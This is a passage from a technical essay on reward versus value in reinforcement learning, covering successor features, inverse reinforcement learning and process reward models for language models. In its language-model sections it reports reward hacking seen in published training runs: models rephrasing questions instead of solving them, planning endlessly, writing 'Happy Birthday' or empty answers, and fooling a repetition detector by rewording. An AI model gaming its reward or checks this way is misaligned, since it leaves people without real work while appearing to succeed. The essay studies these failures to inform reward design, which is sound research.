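Here φ (phi) is a list of features of the step, and w is a list of weights saying how much each feature is wanted. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. If ψ (psi) is the expected discounted sum of the features under a given policy, then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The same weights turn present features into reward and expected future features into value. This form can represent any reward, since one of the features could be the reward itself.

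Suppose the agent at the door can walk two steps to the treasure or one step to the kitchen, and the run ends at either place. One feature counts treasure and the other counts biscuits. With γ = 0.9, the agent stores these successor features for the two routes:

| Route | Stored treasure | Stored biscuits | Value with weights 10 and 2 | Value with weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the treasure | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
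| To the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When the treasure is worth 10, the agent fetches it. If its owner loses interest and the weight drops to 1, the agent recomputes both values with one multiplication each and goes to the kitchen. It doesn't need to practise again, because the building hasn't changed.

Suppose the weights are still 10 and 2 but someone bricks up the passage. The true successor features of the treasure route are now both 0, but the agent still has 0.81 stored for treasure, so it computes a value of 8.1 and walks into the wall. If it fully updates the stored number after each bump, the number shrinks by a tenth each time, and the agent needs 15 bumps before the kitchen looks better. Like the expected visits in M, successor features depend on the dynamics, so a new wall can make them wrong wherever it affects the agent's route.

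Barreto and colleagues prove that an agent that picks the action with the highest stored value across several policies does at least as well as any one of those policies, apart from a loss caused by errors in the values. If no stored value is wrong by more than ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). An error of 8.1 at the door raises this limit to 162, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful until the agent relearns the building.

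The weights can also encode facts about the dynamics. Barreto and colleagues compare them to an animal's taste for food or water, which changes with hunger and thirst, but they also suggest that a weight could reflect a feature's availability. Setting the treasure's weight to 0 because the passage is bricked up would put reachability back into the reward. Writing value as a product of two parts therefore doesn't ensure that what is reachable stays separate from what is wanted.

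In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) use a dynamics module to predict the next state and a reward module to learn a policy and a value function. They retrain only the reward module when the reward changes, and the part that predicts the next state when the dynamics change. They describe the second case as one where the reward and the value function stay the same. But a change in dynamics, such as a new wall, generally changes the value function even though the reward can stay the same, so their reward module still contains information about the dynamics.

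### Learning the two parts from behaviour

Barreto and colleagues assume that the agent receives rewards. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, try to learn features, successor features and weights by watching other agents that pursue different goals in the same environment. The features φ are shared, while each observed agent k has its own ψₖ and wₖ. The method assumes that agents usually choose actions with high values:

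P(action a in state s) is proportional to exp(ψₖ(s, a) · wₖ)

It first fits ψₖ and wₖ to the actions. It then recovers the features by subtracting the discounted future:

φ(s, a) = ψₖ(s, a) − γψₖ(s′, a′)

For an agent on its way to the treasure, the treasure entry of ψ is 0.81 at the door and 0.9 in the passage. The door's own feature is therefore 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. The subtraction removes the door's credit for leading to the treasure.

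But actions don't fully determine the numbers being subtracted, because the agent's choices in the passage stay the same if every action there scores 5 higher. Filos and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the true reward, up to scale, plus a potential-based shaping term. The method therefore can't distinguish a reward from the corresponding advantage. The shaping term doesn't change the best policy under the same dynamics, but it may matter when the learned reward is used under different dynamics. The proof assumes that the observed agents choose according to their true action-values, so it doesn't cover people with false beliefs about what is reachable.

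In a small grid with coins of three colours, the method learned separate features for red, green and yellow coins. Agents trained on its inferred rewards performed 77% as well as agents trained on the true reward. The figure was 92% for driving round a simulated roundabout but only 35% for a fruit-collecting game played from images. Filos and colleagues also created three new tasks by changing which coins earned or lost points. Their agent initially scored from −0.4 to 0.2 on these tasks, but after a single episode it reached the maximum of 1 on all three. An imitation method hadn't improved after one episode and didn't reach the maximum until it was tested after 100. The agent could adapt this quickly because the grid still worked in the same way, so it only had to learn new weights.

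*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) uses successor features for imitation. It considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If an agent's expected features match an expert's, the agent does as well as the expert under every such reward. The agent therefore doesn't need to work out what the expert wants, but it also copies any second-best choice the expert made because a passage was blocked.

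Other recent work trains "behaviour foundation models", which learn successor features for many policies before anyone supplies a reward. Given a reward, the model finds the matching weights and uses the policy it has already learned for them. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a model "for a given dynamical system", so the approach allows for new goals but not for changes in the dynamics, such as new walls. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) obtains the features by predicting the model's internal representation of the next state, much as REED does.

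*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) notes that finding the weights can take a lot of resources and may require human supervision. The usual method is least squares, which picks the weights that best fit a sample of known rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this recovers the reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. Suppose the owner of the house also dislikes mud in the passage and gives it a reward of −3. If the features count only treasure and biscuits, no choice of weights can represent that penalty, so the agent will ignore the mud.

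### Does a cliff edge look like the fall?

Features that encode the dynamics may make it harder to distinguish a state from the states that follow it. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert et al., 2017) describes successor features as making a state's representation similar to those of the states that follow it. If a reward model gives similar scores to similar features, it may score standing at the edge of a cliff almost as badly as falling off. It may also score standing next to treasure almost as highly as taking it, which could make an agent stop there.

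Whether this happens depends on which features the score uses. Suppose a fall has a reward of −100 and ends the run, and the agents in the data step off the edge half the time and otherwise walk safely home. A feature that marks a fall is 0 at the edge and 1 in the fall, so a score based on it gives the correct rewards of 0 and −100. With γ = 0.9, the successor feature at the edge is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so a score based on that feature gives the edge −45. This is the edge's value for the agents in the data, but it is wrong as a reward and as a value for an agent that never steps off.

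The worry applies less directly to REED, because its features describe a state together with an action. Features that predict the next state should separate stepping forward off the edge from stepping back to safety. It is reasonable to score the step forward like the fall, because it causes the fall. Even if the edge and the fall have similar features, the last layer can use the differences between them. But it may not learn to do this from 50 labels if none of the labelled clips shows the difference.

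Features can become too similar to tell states apart. In the robot-arm tasks, successive observations were nearly identical, and the distillation version of REED often collapsed, giving every state the same description and ignoring the actions. Its predictions then matched perfectly but were useless. The contrastive version held up better because it had to distinguish the true next state from others. Both versions compare descriptions with a measure that is the same in either direction. A successor distance could separate the edge from the fall, because the fall is one step from the edge but there may be no way back.

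This collapse shows that prediction training can erase differences between states, but it doesn't show that a working model confuses an edge with a fall. REED's good results on the walking tasks suggest that any blurring was mild, though these results are averages over whole runs and could hide errors in a few dangerous states. A direct test would train reward models with and without prediction on the same labels, then compare their scores just before and just after an irreversible event. A reward model trained without prediction can also misjudge near misses, as happened in Private Eye.

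### An impossible shortcut

People's preferences can also be a poor guide to the dynamics. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) study agents that practise in a world model, a learned imitation of an environment. An agent may learn to exploit any errors in the world model. In one example, two imagined clips lead through a maze to the same goal, one in 7 steps and the other in 3 by passing through a wall. A person may choose the shorter clip when asked which is better at the task, but reject it when asked which is more realistic.

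A preference for the shortcut may correctly reflect what people want. A person who wants to reach the goal quickly would be glad of a way through the wall, and with a reward of −1 per step, the usual formula predicts that people will choose the 3-step clip 98% of the time. The mistake is in the world model. Even an agent with a perfect reward would take the shortcut while practising there, so a better reward model can't fix the problem.

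Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore propose asking about realism separately and using the answers to correct the world model. They keep the logistic formula but replace a clip's total reward with the logarithm of its probability under the world model. For single moves, the formula becomes

P(the person judges move 1 more realistic) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the world model gives to the two moves. If it gives 20% to a move through the wall and 10% to a move that stops at it, it predicts that people will find the impossible move more realistic two times in three. Their answers then push its probability down.

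Learning the dynamics this way from scratch is very inefficient. It took about a million comparisons to match or beat the error reached with 1,000 recorded moves. RENEW instead repairs an existing world model and concentrates its comparisons where several copies of the model disagree. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number spread evenly raised it to 93.2%. At the pace Christiano and colleagues reported, 1,600 comparisons would take a person about one and a half to two hours.

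A computer that knew the true dynamics answered all these questions, so the experiments show that accurate judgements of realism can repair a world model, but they don't test whether people would give accurate judgements. Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that people can, based on research showing that even infants expect objects to be solid. That makes it plausible that people would recognise walking through a wall as unrealistic, but their answers may be less reliable for subtler errors, such as a robot's wheels gripping slightly too well.

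## Do reward models for language models confuse reward with value?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are simple and deterministic, because choosing a token just adds it to the end of the text.

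How the text will continue remains uncertain. Suppose a model has written half a solution to a maths problem, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer. If one solver would finish it correctly 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the half-solution has a value of 0.8 for the first solver and 0.2 for the second. A score for an unfinished answer is therefore a value, and it depends on which solver finishes it. If the model also calls a search engine or waits for a user to reply, the value depends on the search results or the reply too.

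### Scoring the finished answer

A chatbot's reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so during training the language model receives its reward at the last token. Earlier tokens receive only a penalty for straying too far from the original model. A second network, the value model, estimates the final score from each unfinished answer, which helps to determine how much each token contributed. This common set-up already keeps reward and value in separate networks.

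Comparisons of finished answers also leave little room for confusing reward with value. Both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows either of them, so partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all predict the same choices.

In a conversation, though, the user responds, so a person may prefer a reply that asks a good question because of the answer it will lead to. The score then includes value. According to Knox and colleagues, the methods behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots train the model to maximise the score of each reply on its own, which amounts to setting γ to 0. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an agent should maximise the sum of rewards over the whole conversation. But if people judge by regret, the score is an optimal advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest score is the right policy.

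Choosing one reply at a time also works if the score is an action-value. Suppose people rate a clarifying question 3 and an immediate guess 2, then, after the user replies, rate a full answer 4 and another question 3. A chatbot that always picks the highest-scoring reply asks one question and then answers. If engineers instead have it maximize the total score over a conversation that ends when it answers, it can keep earning 3 a turn by asking questions forever.

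### Scoring steps by a solver's success

A single score at the end gives a model little guidance on a long maths problem, so process reward models score each step. Some learn from people who mark steps as correct or incorrect, which is expensive. A cheaper method has a solver complete the solution many times from each step and records how often it reaches the right answer. The result is an action-value for that solver. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that such scores had improved accuracy by only 1–2% over scoring the final answer.

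These scores favour steps that leave the solver in an easy position. A strong solver succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a step that only restates the question, so restating the question scores nearly as high as making progress. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on the success rates of strong solvers, the models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The agent that waits in the passage next to the treasure makes the same mistake.

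Setlur and colleagues instead reward the change in the chance of success:

step reward = solver's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step

Restating the question now earns a reward of 0. They add this reward to the usual credit for a correct final answer and measure the change with a separate solver, called a prover. Measuring it with the model being trained would add nothing, because ordinary training already computes that model's advantages.

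The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. The table shows the reward for a step that doubles the model's own chance of success.

| Attempts, K | Step raises the model's chance from 10% to 20% | Step raises it from 1% to 2% |
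|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

On the easier problem, a prover with 32 attempts nearly always succeeds, so the step barely changes its success rate. On the harder one, it gives the clearest signal. When Setlur and colleagues used provers to guide a small Gemma model from Google as it searched for solutions, a prover with 4 attempts worked better than one with 2 or 32. In reinforcement learning, their step rewards raised accuracy by about 7% over rewarding final answers alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training data. The best prover for a model with 9 billion parameters was a weaker model with 2 billion.

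Rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success removes the credit for being in an easy position, but it still favours routes that suit the prover. Suppose a prover solves a problem 60% of the time. A first step towards algebra raises its chance to 90%, and a first step towards geometry lowers it to 30%. The algebra step gets a reward of 0.3 and the geometry step gets −0.3, even if the model in training is much better at geometry. In their analysis, Setlur and colleagues find that a prover helps more when it distinguishes more sharply between steps, and less when the steps that are good for it differ more from those that are good for the model.

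Potential-based shaping would remove this bias if each step also received credit for the later changes. A correct geometry solution would lose 0.3 at first and then gain 0.7, for a total of 0.4, the same as a correct algebra solution. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own change, so the first step towards geometry still loses 0.3. This immediate feedback speeds up learning, but it also makes the reward depend on the prover's strengths and weaknesses.

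A solver's success rate also doesn't show whether a step is correct, because a good solver can recover from a mistake. Setlur and colleagues accept this, since a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find the answer. Their position is reasonable if people want only the answer, but less so for a proof or a lesson, where people also want the steps to be right.

### Training every token to predict the final score

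A standard reward model produces a number at every token, but training uses only the last one and the others are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, introduces temporally coherent reward modeling, which trains them all. It adds two penalties to the usual one for comparisons:

1. the squared difference between each token's score and the final score;
2. the squared difference between each token's score and the next token's score.

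Both penalties move the earlier score towards the later one, which stays fixed. The mean minimises average squared error, so each token's score moves towards the average final score of answers that begin the same way. That average is a value, and Nikulkov points out that the two penalties match the two standard ways of training a value function.

To test the method, Nikulkov had reward models pick the better of two answers, given either the full answers or only the first half of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

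| Starting model | Whole answers, usual training | Whole answers, coherent training | Half answers, usual training | Half answers, coherent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

The largest model scores half-finished answers nearly as well as finished ones, but the smallest in the table gains little. In one example, an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct ones followed.

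Nikulkov also used ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution. Its score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. A coherent reward model trained on maths problems, with labels only for final answers, averaged 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the best rival with the same kind of labels. The best model trained on step labels scored 78.3, so predicting how an answer will turn out is evidently a limited substitute for labels that show where it went wrong. When trained on general preference data instead of maths data, the coherent model scored only 23.7.

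Since the scores are estimates of value, one network can serve as both the reward model and the value model in reinforcement learning. Nikulkov used a frozen network in both roles, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, while scores from an independent reward model stayed similar. Reward and value remain distinct in this setup because the language model still receives only the final score as its reward. Engineers would confuse the two if they gave the score as a reward at every token, since a long, promising answer could then receive more total reward than a short, finished one. Without discounting, they could safely reward the change in score from each token to the next, because the changes add up to the final score.

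Nikulkov warns that the scores capture the expected outcome after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality". The opening of an ambitious proof may score badly only because the writers in the training data usually failed to finish such proofs. If the language model learns to finish them, the score is out of date. The frozen network worked well despite this, but with the settings used, errors in a value model make training noisier without changing, on average, which answers training favours. The same errors would do more damage in a reward.

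The scores also only approximate averages. Partway through an answer, high scores tended to be too low and low scores too high, so the network wasn't making full use of the text it had been given.

### Rewards read off a trained model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on people's comparisons. Engineers can then recover an implicit reward by checking which tokens the training made more likely:

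implicit reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1 and training raises a token's probability from 20% to 40%, the token's implicit reward is 0.07.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that for a perfectly trained model this number equals

r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

where the values also take account of the penalty for straying from the original model. This is the optimal advantage, a shaped reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a whole answer the values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt is the same for every answer to it, so comparisons of finished answers can't show whether a token is good in itself or only promising.

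In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry level to management. The implicit rewards identified both errors, although the training data contained ratings only of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the researchers checked such examples by eye and didn't measure how often the rewards identify errors.

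They also show that any language model's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, are optimal action-values for some reward. The result is weaker than it sounds, because that reward can be whatever makes the model's behaviour optimal, and only the preference data connects it to what people want.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, use this result to let a model grade its own tokens while it trains. They add up the implicit rewards from the start of the answer to the current token. Apart from a constant, this total equals the reward so far plus the value of what lies ahead (the bootstrapped return). Each token's credit is this total minus the average total of other answers at the same position. A filler word after a strong opening therefore gets credit for the opening,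 the same flaw that Setlur and colleagues found in raw success rates. Even so, Wu and colleagues report 12.9% higher accuracy than a standard method that rewards only final answers. They also keep the reward for a correct final answer, which limits the harm.

Implicit rewards have another weakness, unrelated to value. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same language models on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. The table shows how often each kind correctly ranked new pairs of complete answers.

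| Test | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal features, which are similar for sentences with similar meanings. An implicit reward rises only when the exact words become more likely, and making one wording more likely can make another less likely. In a simpler test with answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, both kinds of model ranked the answers perfectly in their original wording. When the answers were paraphrased, the ordinary models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right 2% of the time.

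Another explanation was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce any, so recognising answers doesn't require being able to write them. The gap is a scoring error rather than a confusion of reward with value, since nothing follows a complete answer.

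### Adding up step scores

Even accurate step scores can do harm, depending on how training combines them. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human labels of whether each step was correct. Its scores therefore didn't come from a solver's chance of success. They then compared two ways of scoring an answer with steps 1 to n:

sum: r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

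minimum: the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ

Suppose a sound step scores 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5.

| Answer | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sound planning steps, no solution | 5 | 0.5 |
| Correct solution in six steps | 3 | 0.5 |
| Six steps, one of them wrong | 2 | −0.5 |

If a model is trained on the sum of its step rewards, it does best by planning forever, because planning is safe and each calculation risks an error. Using the minimum removes this incentive, since extra steps add no reward. When Cheng and colleagues used the sum, training collapsed at training step 25. The model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it, and its average score on five maths tests fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3.

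Of the reported failures, this one comes closest to confusing reward with value. People want a sound plan because it leads to a solution, but summing the scores rewards the plan as if people wanted it for itself. The scores contained no estimate of the future, however. The labels were about correctness, and the problem came from adding them up.

Using the minimum also has a flaw, because an answer can earn a good score by containing nothing wrong. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, every run eventually failed, one at training step 270. The models wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The 49.3 comes from the best saved version of the model. The reward model reads from left to right, so the high score it gives a harmless opening doesn't reflect the fact that the answer stops there. This is partly a scoring error, since "Happy Birthday" is not a step towards solving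 the problem. It also resembles shaping with a potential that the designer forgot to set to 0 at the end, because the model keeps the credit for a promising start after it has stopped.

In another failure, models wrote the whole solution as a single step. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline, the typical score that training subtracts to see whether an answer did better than others. One version took the other answers' average score per step and subtracted it once for each step in the answer. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step answer loses 1 and a one-step answer loses only 0.1, so the models learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps. This arithmetic could cause the failure even if the step scores were perfect.

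Checking final answers against known solutions for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 and eliminated the empty answers. But a run that combined these checks with doubled step scores broke down at step 365. From step 361, the program that checked final answers began accepting long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and within five updates the model was producing little else. Cheng and colleagues tried marking repetitive answers as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector couldn't catch. The breakdown was caused by errors in the final-answer check, not by summing the step scores or confusing reward with value, and taking the minimum of the step scores can't correct those errors.

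## What happens to a learned reward when the dynamics change?

A language model's basic dynamics never change, but a robot's do when walls are moved, its motors wear out, or it goes from a simulator to a real floor. A reward that captures only what people want should still lead to the right behaviour after such a change.

Much of the research on this question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of from comparisons. Engineers record an expert, assume that the expert usually chooses good actions, and look for a reward that would make those actions good. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on control theory. They also explain that any reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour is enough for imitation in the same environment, but predicting what the expert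 would do in a changed environment requires the expert's actual reward.

### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same best policy under every dynamics in the set. A reward can therefore be disentangled for small changes in the dynamics, such as a slippery floor, but not for large ones.

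Their method, AIRL, trains a network to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent trains to pass for the expert. When the network can no longer tell them apart, its score for an action equals the expert's advantage. That is a valid reward in the training environment, but it favours whatever the expert did there. Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two learned functions:

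score = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g depends only on the current state, and h can absorb any shaping. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. The agent can then use g alone as its reward in a new environment.

This recovery also requires a condition on the dynamics. For example, a robot on a chessboard might have to step to an adjacent square every turn, and a learned reward might add 1 to the true reward on every black square and subtract 1/γ on every white one. After discounting, these extras add up to the same total on every route from a given square, so they can't be inferred from the expert's behaviour. If the robot later gets a brake, an agent trained on this reward may stop on a black square and collect the extra 1 every turn for ever.

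Fu and colleagues' condition rules this out. It requires all states to be linked, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. The chessboard fails the condition because black squares are linked only to black squares. If the robot could already wait during the recordings, every square would be linked to its neighbours. Cao and colleagues point out that linked states are not always enough, because if the expert has only one action, with random outcomes, all the states may be linked but the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward. They prove that, when outcomes are random, the reward can be recovered if the expert has, in each state, at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

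### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL by learning a reward in one environment and training a new agent on it in another. In the first test, the expert went round the left side of a wall to reach a goal, and the new agent had to go round the right. Only the version of AIRL whose reward depended on the state alone consistently led agents to the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged agents to take the old path, which was now blocked.

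In the second test, the expert was a simulated four-legged ant that ran forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl forwards on its hind legs, for an average return of 130. This was less than half the 316 it earned when trained on the true reward. Reusing a policy copied from the healthy ant gave −59.

Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance when the dynamics stay the same. For a simulated cheetah with its usual body, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward. A state-only reward can't directly penalize actions, for example for the effort they take.

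### Two ways to store the same bonus

Fu and colleagues also state that a reward must depend only on the state to be disentangled for all dynamics. This holds for rewards that take a state and an action as input. Taken literally, though, the claim contradicts the shaping theorem, because a shaped reward also depends on the next state and is still disentangled for all dynamics.

The difference shows up in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a wall at each end. The agent starts in cell 3 and earns 1 for every step it spends in cell 5. It has two buttons, one to move left and one to move right. A designer adds potential-based shaping with γ = 0.9, where a cell's potential is minus the number of steps from it to cell 5. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 then earns a bonus of −0.9 + 2 = 1.1, and moving to cell 2 earns −2.7 + 2 = −0.7.

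One reward model assigns this bonus based on the old cell and the new cell. Another assigns it based on the old cell and the button pressed, so it gives 1.1 for pressing the right button in cell 3. The two models give the same reward at every step until someone swaps the wires so that the right button moves the agent left. The table shows the total discounted reward from cell 3, including the true reward.

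| Bonus stored by | Controls | Go to cell 5 and stay | Go to the left wall and keep pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new cell | Original | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Old cell and button | Original | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Old and new cell | Swapped | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Old cell and button | Swapped | −0.6 | 12.7 |

With the first model, going to cell 5 is always better by 8.1, as under the true reward. The second model rewards the agent for pressing the right button. That button now takes the agent to the left wall, where it can earn 1.3 a step by pressing the button forever. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) explain in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* that such failures occur because a bonus for a state and an action contains a prediction of the next state, and that prediction is wrong once the dynamics change.

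The first model can still guide an agent poorly. Suppose the way from cell 4 to cell 5 is blocked and a new passage opens from cell 1 to cell 5. The best policy is now to go left, and it is also best under the shaped reward, by a margin of 7.29. But the first step left loses 0.7 and a step right gains 1.1, so the bonus initially steers a learning agent towards the dead end and may slow its learning.

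### What unlimited data leaves open

More data from the same environment can't always distinguish a true reward from a shaped one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward, even when the data is unlimited.

| Data | What the data can't determine |
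|---|---|
| Choices of an expert who favours better actions but sometimes picks others | Shaping, and how a step's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Choices of an expert who always picks a best action | The same, plus any other change that leaves the best actions the same |
| Comparisons of clips, with errors that follow the logistic formula | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with the same kind of errors | Shaping with an equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |

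Comparisons of clips do best here, but only because the analysis assumes people judge by partial return and compare clips of every length, including single steps and empty clips. If people compared only clips of equal length, their comparisons would not determine the added constant either.

How a reward is divided among outcomes matters when their probabilities change. In the house example, the floor behind the door collapses half the time. Suppose the true reward for crossing is 0 either way, but a learned reward gives +10 when the floor collapses and −10 when it holds. Both average 0, so they explain the expert's choices equally well. If someone repairs the floor, the learned reward for crossing becomes −10. The treasure adds only 8.1 from the door, so an agent trained on this reward stays where it is.

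Impossible steps are an extreme case of the same problem. If a wall separates the kitchen from the treasure, nobody can walk through it, so the data don't constrain the reward for doing so. That reward starts to matter if someone puts a door in the wall. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any change in dynamics, a reward function can fit the original data perfectly and still assign arbitrary average rewards to all the actions whose effects have changed. The result applies to any data that don't determine how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, including an expert's choices.

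This is a worst case. A real network will estimate the reward for a new step from similar steps, and the estimate may be accurate. The proof also relies on rewards that can depend on the next state. A state-only reward assigns the treasure room one number, however the agent gets in. But it can't express that people would mind if the agent got in by breaking a window, unless the state records the damage.

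### Watching people in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues show that an expert's behaviour in a single environment leaves one unknown in the reward for each state. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on both consists of nk numbers. The probabilities of the expert's actions add up to 1 in each state, so behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that these correspond to the value function. Whatever values we assign to the states, exactly one reward has those values and produces the observed behaviour. In the corridor, which has five cells and two buttons, the reward consists of 10 numbers and behaviour provides 5 independent numbers.

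A second environment can supply the missing information. The reward that stores its bonus by button predicts that people will mostly press the right button after the swap. If they mostly press the left one, we can reject that reward. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant if the dynamics or discount factors differ in a suitable way. The corridor with its two sets of controls meets this condition. Under further conditions, watching people work towards a deadline can also be enough, because their choices change as the deadline approaches.

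The proof assumes that the expert knows the dynamics and chooses each action with a probability that depends on its value in a known way. An expert who hasn't noticed the swap will keep pressing the right-hand button, and the learner will infer that they want to be at the left wall. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in measuring behaviour can cause large errors in the learned reward if the equations from the two environments are nearly redundant, as when the environments are almost alike.

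In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to other kinds of feedback, including comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the possible runs in that environment don't vary in every feature that matters. For example, if every route through a building crosses the same amount of mud, comparing routes can't show how much people mind mud.

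The method first picks environments that reveal something new about the reward, then picks the most informative feedback within them. The experiment used 50 small generated grids with different layouts, 10 of which were kept for testing. The reward learned from this feedback led to the best possible behaviour in the test grids, while the same amount of feedback spread at random led to substantially worse behaviour. The method needed only about four to seven of the training grids, depending on the kind of feedback. But the program that chose the feedback already knew the true reward, so the experiment shows how much well-chosen environments can reveal but doesn't show how a designer who doesn't know the reward should choose them.

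### Testing a reward by retraining

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a new agent on it under changed dynamics, as Fu and colleagues did. Luo and colleagues ran this test on four simulated walking and running tasks, with 20 randomly chosen strengths of gravity. After each update to the agent, they checked whether the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether the agent had improved. The table shows how often the two rewards agreed.

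| Task | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 53% | 57% | 91% |
| Cheetah | 51% | 29% | 92% |
| Hopper | 24% | 56% | 93% |
| Two-legged walker | 42% | 61% | 94% |

Luo and colleagues' own method, DARL, trains a reward model's features to contain as little information about the next state as possible, so that the reward can't include a hidden prediction of it. REED does the opposite and trains the features to predict the next state. Without DARL's restriction, an agent could still learn to make the cheetah run under normal gravity but learned nothing under changed gravity. Too strong a restriction also hurt performance, because the features then lost information that the reward needed.

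The low scores for state-only AIRL are only weak evidence against Fu and colleagues' theory, because Luo and colleagues found a second problem unrelated to dynamics. By the end of training, the network that compares the agent with the expert has been trained mostly on competent agents for some time and no longer scores clumsy ones reliably. A new agent starts out clumsy, so it gets bad guidance. DARL addresses this by averaging the rewards from networks saved throughout training.

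### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Retraining is slow, and testing a half-trained policy on a real robot can be dangerous. When the new agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. If a designer has a trusted reward, perhaps one that experts have labelled by hand, they can compare the learned reward with it directly.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC for this purpose. It first removes any shaping from each reward R:

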